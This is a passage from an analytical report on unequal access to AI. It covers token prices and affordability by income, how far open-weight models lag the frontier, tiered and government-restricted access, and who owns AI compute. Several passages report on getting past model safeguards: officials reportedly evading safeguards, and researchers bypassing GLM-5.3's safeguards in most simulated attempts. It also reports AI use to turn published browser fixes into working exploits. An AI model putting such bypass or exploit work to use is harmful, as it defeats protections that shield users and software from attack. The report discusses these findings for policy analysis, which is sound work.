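Developers can also tune models to well-known tests or train them on text that contains the questions. Cheap models would then reach the chosen score without the ability it is meant to represent. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that his capability scale relies on and found signs consistent with this problem in six. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it cut the estimated fall in price from 53% to 30% a year under one common correction for measurement error. Under the method he had chosen in advance, the estimate dropped from 40%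 to 29% a year, and the 29% figure is statistically compatible with no fall. Price trends depend on how far apart models are in capability, so a stable ranking doesn't establish how fast prices are falling.

### When a cheaper model costs more

Prices per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in pairs on each of nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

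A million input tokens plus a million output tokens had a list price of $3.50 with Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 with GPT-5.2. Yet running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2, mostly because Gemini used about 209 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 about 34 million. On one lottery problem, both models gave the right answer by a similar method, but Gemini used 25 times as many reasoning tokens. Reasoning token use can also vary by up to 9.7 times when the same model answers the same question repeatedly, which makes it hard for someone on a tight budget to know what a request will cost.

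Roodman and Bye avoid this problem by measuring the cost per question. But a test question is much shorter than most paid work, and the evidence on whole tasks is mixed. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, uses measured costs per task and finds that a given capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Zhu also estimated prices per completed task but could not establish that they had fallen. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI lists as the cheapest way to reach a given score. His result therefore doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate, but it leaves open how much people who need a finished piece of work benefit from that fall.

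### Why the newest capability stays expensive

New models usually arrive at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year, so the price of a given level of capability fell only because models got better. Over a longer period, the list prices of leading models fell. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens in 2023, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14 in early 2026. But newer models often produce thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer. In the same tests, total costs ranged from $23 for MiniMax-M2.5 to $1,169 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

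The price premium for a new ability can disappear quickly. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. Before that, mainly well-funded organizations could afford advanced reasoning. Competition removed the premium for that generation of models, but the next new ability could start out just as expensive.

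Buyers also respond to falling prices by switching to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the price of a given capability falls by about 70% a year, but the average price buyers pay per token falls by only 17%. The average price would have fallen much further if buyers had stayed at the same level of capability.

Long tasks for AI agents add to the cost of the frontier. An agent works in steps, and in a simple design the model rereads everything so far at each step. If every step adds k tokens, then over n steps the model reads:

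total tokens = k × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens over a 10-step task, which costs 19 cents at GPT-5.2's input price. Over a 100-step task, it reads 10.1 million tokens, which costs almost $18, or 92 times as much. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently read, which lowers the bill considerably, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. The OpenAI employee who uses 100 billion tokens a month would owe at least $175,000 a month at the same undiscounted price.

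### The affordability ratio

The affordability ratio compares a price with what a person earns:

affordability ratio = (price of an AI service) / (income over the same period)

A $20 monthly plan costs 10% of a $200 monthly income and 0.3% of a $7,000 one. The table shows this percentage for three monthly prices, using rounded figures for average national income per person. OpenAI charged $200 for its Pro plan when the plan launched in 2024, $20 is the usual price of a standard plan in the United States, and some companies sell cheaper plans in Asia for about $5.

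| Monthly income | Roughly the average in | $200 plan | $20 plan | $5 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | United States | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| $400 | Indonesia | 50% | 5% | 1.3% |
| $225 | India | 89% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| $90 | Ethiopia | 222% | 22% | 5.6% |
| $50 | Malawi | 400% | 40% | 10% |

The United Nations' Broadband Commission set a target for entry-level internet service to cost less than 2% of average monthly income. By that standard, a $20-a-month AI plan is affordable where the average income is above $1,000 a month, and a $5 plan where it is above $250. In Malawi, a plan would have to cost less than $1 a month. The standard is lenient for AI, since people need to pay for the internet as well.

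National averages also understate the affordability ratio for most people. If the poorer half of a population receives a quarter of the country's income, its average income is half the national average, so its ratio is twice as high.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, or about $4.60, when Plus cost 1,999 rupees there. This lowered the price of a paid plan from about 10% of average monthly income to 2%, the UN threshold. When Go reached the United States in January 2026, it cost $8, or 1.7 times the Indian price. Average income is about 31 times as high in the United States, so regional pricing offset only a small part of that difference.

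Companies have also given paid plans away. From November 2025, OpenAI offered a free year of Go to people in India who signed up, and Google offered 18 months of its AI Pro plan through the telecom company Jio. These offers temporarily bring the ratio to zero. The first free years of Go were due to run out in November 2026, and introductory prices can be a poor guide to later ones, as the price rises for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash show. Jio's offer also required a 5G phone and an unlimited 5G plan, which excluded many of the people least able to pay for AI.

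Permanent free plans have a price-to-income ratio of zero at any income, so the ratio is almost useless for comparing countries unless it refers to a fixed service, such as a certain number of messages a month to a certain model. Someone on a free plan in Malawi and someone on a $200 plan in California can both afford "ChatGPT", but the second person gets far more use of the strongest models.

### Electricity, devices and data

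A free chatbot still requires a device, electricity and an internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, estimated in November 2025 that 2.2 billion people were offline. In 2024, 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa used the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, according to ITU figures cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

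Adding these costs changes the ratio:

full ratio = (AI + data + electricity + device price / months of use) / (monthly income)

Suppose a person with an income of $50 a month buys a $60 phone that lasts three years, and spends $3 a month on data and 50 cents on charging. That comes to about $5.20 a month, so a free chatbot has a full ratio of 10%. The same spending is 0.07% of an income of $7,000 a month. The phone is the hardest part to pay for because the full price is due at once and exceeds a month's income. People who already have a phone and data for other reasons pay almost nothing extra for text, since 900 answers of 500 words use about 3 megabytes. Voice and images use much more.

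A phone, data and charging now cost more than a basic level of AI. Asking 30 science questions a day, or 900 a month, would have cost $270 at the January 2025 price for a model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond, and 36 cents at the mid-2026 price. For someone with an income of $50 a month, the cost fell from more than five times their income to 0.7% of it. The token premium could raise the cost in some languages, but even if it tripled, it would be about a fifth of the cost of the phone, data and charging.

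### Will falling prices close the gap?

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* makes the optimistic argument that, if current trends continue, "any AI capability that exists today will soon be available for very cheap". It reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier, and argues that models a personal computer can run are accessible to billions of people. It is doubtful that billions of people can run the strongest of these models, because most personal computers lack a powerful graphics card. A high-end card can cost $2,000, which is nine months' average income in India and more than three years' in Malawi.

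The argument is stronger for basic services that run on a company's computers, because their price is already low enough for a government, a charity or advertisers to cover. But a lower price doesn't help people who are offline, and differences in internet access account for roughly half of the gap in AI use between North and South, by the earlier calculation from Microsoft's figures. People who are online in the least connected countries use AI about as much as people online elsewhere, so the price of AI itself is probably not what keeps most people there from using it.

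Some of today's low prices may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. If investors stopped covering the losses, free plans could become more limited even while the technology kept getting cheaper.

For the newest capabilities, falling prices lead to a delay. Suppose every new capability starts at the same price and people everywhere spend the same share of their income on AI. Someone with 1/r of an American's income then has to wait until the price has fallen by a factor of r:

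access lag = ln(r) / b

Here b is the slope from the price trend, and the access lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when a given group can use it. The table assumes that Americans can afford each capability as soon as it appears.

| Rate of price fall | Lag at $200 a month (r = 35) | Lag at $50 a month (r = 140) |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
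| 70% a year (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 3.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 40% a year (Zhu) | 7.0 years | 9.7 years |

The first row is the most relevant to people who can switch to the cheapest model, and free plans can shorten the wait further. The calculation leaves out other costs and models that nobody outside the developer can buy. It shows that the lag doesn't shrink as long as prices keep falling at the same rate and new capabilities keep appearing at the old starting price, so poorer users eventually get each capability, but by then richer users have a newer one.

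How much people lose by using an older model depends on what they use it for. A student in Malawi who wants help with algebra loses little if the model is two years old, because algebra hasn't changed. But a programmer there may lose contracts to programmers in California whose agents can finish in an afternoon what an older model can't do at all.

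## Who can use the strongest models

Some models are unavailable to the public at any price because developers keep them for their own staff or offer them only to organizations they have vetted. Governments also sometimes order developers to block whole groups of customers. The table gives a 2026 example of each tier of access.

| Tier | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | The developer's staff and anyone it invites |
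| Selected partners | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organizations vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical work |
| Paid | Claude Fable 5.2 | Paying customers in countries Anthropic serves |
| Free with limits | ChatGPT's free plan | Anyone in a country OpenAI serves, up to a usage limit |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Anyone who owns or rents enough hardware |

The internal tier is the hardest to document because developers do not have to announce unreleased systems. Epoch AI listed one such system, the AI co-mathematician, as unreleased in May 2026.

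Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable to all users because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) mentions both Anthropic's program for cyber defenders and OpenAI's, which is called Daybreak. Mythos and Fable would probably get similar scores on a test of general ability, so the scores would not show the difference between what vetted organizations and ordinary customers can do.

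Free access to the strongest models can be brief. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, free users could try it only until the end of the month (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Within days the US government intervened and Anthropic switched the model off, so free users had it for less than a week unless Anthropic extended the offer.

### Restrictions by country

AI companies choose which countries to serve. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in countries it excludes, such as China.

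Governments can overrule these choices. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Americans lost access as well, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

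The reason for the order is still unclear. Anthropic said it received no details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known (Free Press Journal, *US Orders Anthropic To Restrict Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, but the company still didn't know why they had been imposed (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

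The shutdown lasted about two and a half weeks, too short to stand out in quarterly figures on AI use, but it showed customers abroad that they could lose a model overnight. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

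### How to estimate the access lag

The earlier estimates of the access lag came from price trends. Researchers can also estimate it from test scores. They take the best model a group can use and look up when the frontier first reached the same score:

access lag = D − T

Here D is the date the group gets the model, and T is the earliest date any model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a version in which the group is people who rely on open weights and T is the date a closed model first reached the score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on a general index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Although this lag was short, the difference in score was considerable, because the best closed model, Fable 5, already scored 60.

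The lag also depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If open models always arrived 64 days behind and a new one came every 60 days, users would be 94 days behind on average. Figures for release days therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on a typical day.

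### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It used the ECI for an estimate in October 2025, which it updated in May 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier assessment. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an estimate for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gives another.

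| Estimate | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
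| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide that one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores and recalculates the index. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate must instead exceed the closed model's, the lag grows from four months to six. The 5% rule also favours models with uncertain scores, because it is harder to show that such a model is significantly worse.

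A single model's ECI score can be very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both fall inside that interval, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The average gap between the best open and closed models is more precise, because comparing models within the same sample removes errors they share. Epoch AI estimates this gap at 8 points for January to May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

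The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI also suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, which would mean its four-month estimate is too low.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows how much a model's position can vary with the measure used, which makes one good result in coding weak evidence about its other abilities. US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, but Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the lag was now close to a matter of weeks, as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's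 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The lag was 95 days on Raschka's broader index. In NIST's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

A model can also be only slightly behind on benchmarks but much less useful. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was only 130 days behind in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that businesses pay for.

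### Home computers

Few people can run the best open models on their own computers. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American model in Raschka's comparison, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 550 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Most users would have to rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model.

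The estimate that models on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the strongest models dates from August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The ECI data allow a rough check for early 2026. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for a high-end card if compressed, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. The uncertainty interval for the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, and Epoch AI tested a version hosted by Alibaba, which may do better than a compressed copy run at home.

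### Internal models

No public data show how many months pass, on average, between a developer gaining a capability and releasing it, but a few cases give a lower limit. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a version of it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before it released Fable 5 to the public. In both cases, the developer's own staff must have had the model for some time before the announcement.

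Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones count from the closed model's public release, so they leave out the time when only the developer's staff can use it. If the staff are three months ahead of customers, and people who rely on open weights are four months behind those customers, then the open-weight users are seven months behind the staff. The seven-month gap may matter more for questions about power, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

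### When a constant lag hides a growing difference

If the lag stays the same, the difference in capability equals whatever the frontier gained during the lag. Faster progress therefore makes it larger. A common measure of capability is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. If this length doubles every d months and the lag is L months, then:

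(task length at the frontier) / (task length for the group behind) = 2^(L/d)

Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. These estimates imply that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The table holds the lag at 4.4 months and uses a hypothetical frontier model that can handle 12-hour tasks.

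| Frontier doubles every | Ratio | Task length for open models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 8.2 hours |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 | 6.9 hours |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 4.3 hours |
| 2 months | 4.6 | 2.6 hours |

The gap between frontier and open models, measured in hours of task length, grows even if both keep doubling at the same pace. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, frontier models go from 12-hour tasks to 48-hour tasks in 11 months, and open models go from 6.9 hours to 27.6. The ratio stays at 1.74, but the difference grows from about 5 hours to about 20. Someone whose tasks take an hour wouldn't notice the difference, since both kinds of model can do them.

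AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to gentic.news' *Claude Mythos Clears All UK Cyberattack Simulators, Doubling Speed Revised*. With a lag of five months, this raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.1.

Open models could also catch up. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date, though it warned that a single benchmark might be incomplete evidence. The lag on 3 December was three months, by Raschka's count.

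### The safety argument for uneven access

When OpenAI began in 2015, Altman said that everything it developed would be available to everyone. He expected many AIs, used by many people, to keep the occasional bad actor in check. Within a week, the blogger Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this openness could be disastrous.

Alexander imagines a careful developer who has worked out how to build very powerful AI but wants to test it before switching it on. If she publishes her work, a careless developer can download it and skip the tests, so the least careful person sets the pace for everyone. The danger depends on AI going from weak to superhuman very quickly and being hard to control. In that case, rival AIs would have no time to balance one another, and nobody would really have an AI to use. Alexander concedes that if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, wide access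 makes sense because it stops a single owner from gaining too much power. He gives little weight to inequality, since software costs almost nothing to copy and premium versions for the rich are a small evil next to human extinction.

So far, many competing models have reached similar capabilities within a few months of each other, which is closer to Alexander's slow scenario than to his fast one. That could change if progress speeds up so much that a lead of a few months gives a decisive advantage.

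Current restrictions mostly address people misusing AI, which worried Alexander much less than AI that nobody controls. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Because Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, Anthropic first gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

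This is an argument for delay, since similar capabilities eventually reach open models. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. After an open release, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor users or recall the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI also had little difficulty getting past the safeguards of the open models it tested.

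In the clearest case, the delay has been about five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, performs about as well in three new attack simulations as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The value of five months depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws they find. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after Mozilla published the fixes but before users received them. A restricted model that finds thousands of flaws can therefore also help attackers if fixes become public faster than people install them.

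### Who loses from restrictions

Restrictions also keep strong models from defenders who are not on the list. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, an argument similar to Altman's from 2015. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since a technology company with security engineers can start using a new model at once, while a hospital mostly depends on its suppliers.

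Poorer countries have a related complaint. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, risk exclusion from AI's benefits. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for responsible openness of models and fair access to compute and data. Some benefits of restricted models cross borders. If a vetted partner repairs a widely used operating system, a clinic in Malawi benefits when it installs the update. But vetted partners might never examine the software that a Malawian bank or ministry wrote for itself.

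Adan and colleagues propose sharing economic gains and transferring technology while preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Many uses in poorer countries don't need a frontier model. Mozilla, for example, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Restricting cyber and biological capabilities does such users little harm, but banning all open weights would harm them greatly.

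Better data could settle part of this dispute. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk. Developers could report when an internal model first reached a given score, so that others could measure the hidden part of the access lag. They could also publish how many organizations apply for restricted models, how many they accept, and from which countries and sectors. Low access in poor countries may be an outreach problem if few organizations there apply, or a problem with the criteria if many apply and are rejected.

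To judge whether the delay improves security, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws found by selected partners were repaired on users' machines before an open model could exploit them. They would also need to know how many real attacks used open models and how many used closed ones. If most attackers use closed models despite the safeguards, withholding open weights would achieve less than its supporters expect. If attacks jump after each strong open release, and most flaws found during the delay have been repaired by then, the case for the delay becomes much stronger.

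## Who owns and controls computing power

Companies with more compute can train stronger models and run them for more people. Figures on who "has" compute can refer to the country where the chips are, the company that owns them, the company that rents them, or the people who use the models that run on them.

Different companies own and control the computing power at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI lists the data centre's owner as SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and its user as Anthropic, a competitor.

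| Question | Colossus 1 |
|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | United States |
| Who owns them? | SpaceXAI |
| Who rents them? | Anthropic |
| Who uses the models? | People around the world who use Claude |

Americans account for about a fifth of Claude use, so if Colossus 1 handles a typical mix of Claude requests, more than three quarters of them come from abroad. A map of computing power by location or owner would still assign the whole site to the United States. When SpaceX began renting out the site, use of its compute passed from one AI developer to another, but no chip moved or changed owner.

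Chips can also be in a different country from their owner. Megaspeed, a cloud company that Epoch AI discusses in its research on smuggling, is Singaporean and has data centres in Malaysia. If a Chinese developer rented chips there to run a chatbot for Indonesians, four countries would have some claim to the same compute.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds similar mismatches across the whole industry, from raw materials to finished models. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

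### How researchers estimate compute

There is no public register of AI chips, so researchers work backwards from money and electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the chip makers' revenue, which gives the number of chips sold when divided by their average price. Epoch AI then converts different chips to a common unit named after Nvidia's H100 chip:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips) × (operations per second of the chip) / (operations per second of an H100)

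Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This conversion uses each chip's maximum speed and ignores its memory and software. Two companies with the same total can therefore get different amounts of work done. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

Estimating each buyer's share of the chips is harder. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's share. Epoch AI attributes about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024 to Meta. Data centres brought in 88% of that revenue, and Meta presumably bought few gaming chips, so its share of data-centre sales was about 11% (9.5/0.88). Epoch AI raised the figure to 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, the share of Meta's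 capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during a building boom, which seemed implausible.

Electricity use provides a separate estimate of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a higher estimate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is plausible because newer chips do more work per watt.

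For companies that disclose less, researchers can study the data centres themselves. Satellite images show cooling equipment, and its size indicates how much heat a site can remove and therefore how much power its chips can draw. Researchers can check this estimate against permits for generators and substations. But the images don't show whether the halls are full of chips or whose programs the chips run. Epoch AI's list of large data centres also covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

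Sales records show only the first buyer of a chip, which is often a company that assembles servers, and it can take weeks or months more before the chip is running. World Trade Atlas notes that customs codes don't separate AI chips from other chips and computers, and that trade data credit ports that only pass goods on. The two sides of a trade can also report different amounts. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. China's own systems are especially hard to count. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for China's large computing clusters as lower bounds because the figures include only verified systems.

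Some published totals of computing power are implausible. Voronoi, a data graphics site, credits ten countries with 79 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. Voronoi's figure may include data centres not yet built. Voronoi also equates its total with 79 exaflops, which is about a thousand times too low for that many H100s.

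### Shares by country

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. IFP, an American think tank, estimates the US share at roughly 75%. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan used to be leaders in supercomputing but now have only marginal roles in AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

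The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%. The United States therefore has around 75 times as much AI compute per person as the world outside these two countries. AI use is far more even. By Microsoft's estimate, the share of Americans who use AI is less than twice the global share.

Training is even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the compute used to train notable models, grouped by the developer's country, and finds that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of it. This measure doesn't show where the chips were located.

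The United States has a smaller share when measured by number of data centres. It has 5,427, or 45% of the world's total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. But this measure gives a giant AI site the same weight as a building full of ordinary web servers.

A Microsoft report published in November 2025 found that the United States and China together host 86% of "global data center capacity". This widely cited figure covers data centres in general, and it measures where they are rather than who owns them. It is only slightly higher than the two countries' combined share of AI compute, which is 82% according to Epoch AI's figures. The larger problem is that a combined share doesn't show how capacity is split between the two countries. If each had 43%, the HHI would be at least 0.37, but if one had 76% and the other 10%, it would be at least 0.59.

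Percentages also don't show how many countries have nothing. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute checked the websites of nine large cloud companies at the end of 2024 and found hubs where customers could rent AI chips in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of these hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a similar method in 2025. Counting hubs gives large and small hubs equal weight, so Chinese companies appear to have 30% of the total, far more than their share of the chips. It also leaves out compute that companies keep for themselves, including most of Meta's.

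### Shares by owner and tenant

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The estimate that Chinese companies own 5% of computing power leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Including these chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%, so they may explain much of the difference between the 5% that Chinese companies own and the 10% located in China.

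OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware but rent a great deal. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column gives each estimate as a share of the world total of 20 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 8% |
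| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3% |

The five used about 31% of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs other products, such as the systems that choose ads and posts for Google's and Meta's users, or belongs to smaller companies. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most.

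It isn't always clear which company to count as the user of computing power. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, and developers like OpenAI may be unable to redirect that compute to their research. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts, so it leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total but includes similar arrangements in Anthropic's. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, this choice could change the estimates by 10% to 25%.

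A developer's total compute also overstates how much is used to serve the public. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training, and the other half to run models for its users.

### How many holders are there, in effect?

The table shows the HHI for these shares with the holders grouped in different ways. The calculations by owner assign Google 25% and split the other hyperscalers' 46% equally among them, which gives the lowest possible HHI. A split of 20%, 12%, 9% and 5% would raise the first result by owner from 0.12 to 0.13.

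| Holders | How they are grouped | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | US, China, many tiny others | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Countries | US, China, all others as one | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Countries | China against everyone else | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Owners | Five hyperscalers, many tiny others | 0.12 | 8.7 |
| Owners | Five hyperscalers, China as one, all others as one | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| Owners | Hyperscalers as one, China as one, many tiny others | 0.51 | 2.0 |
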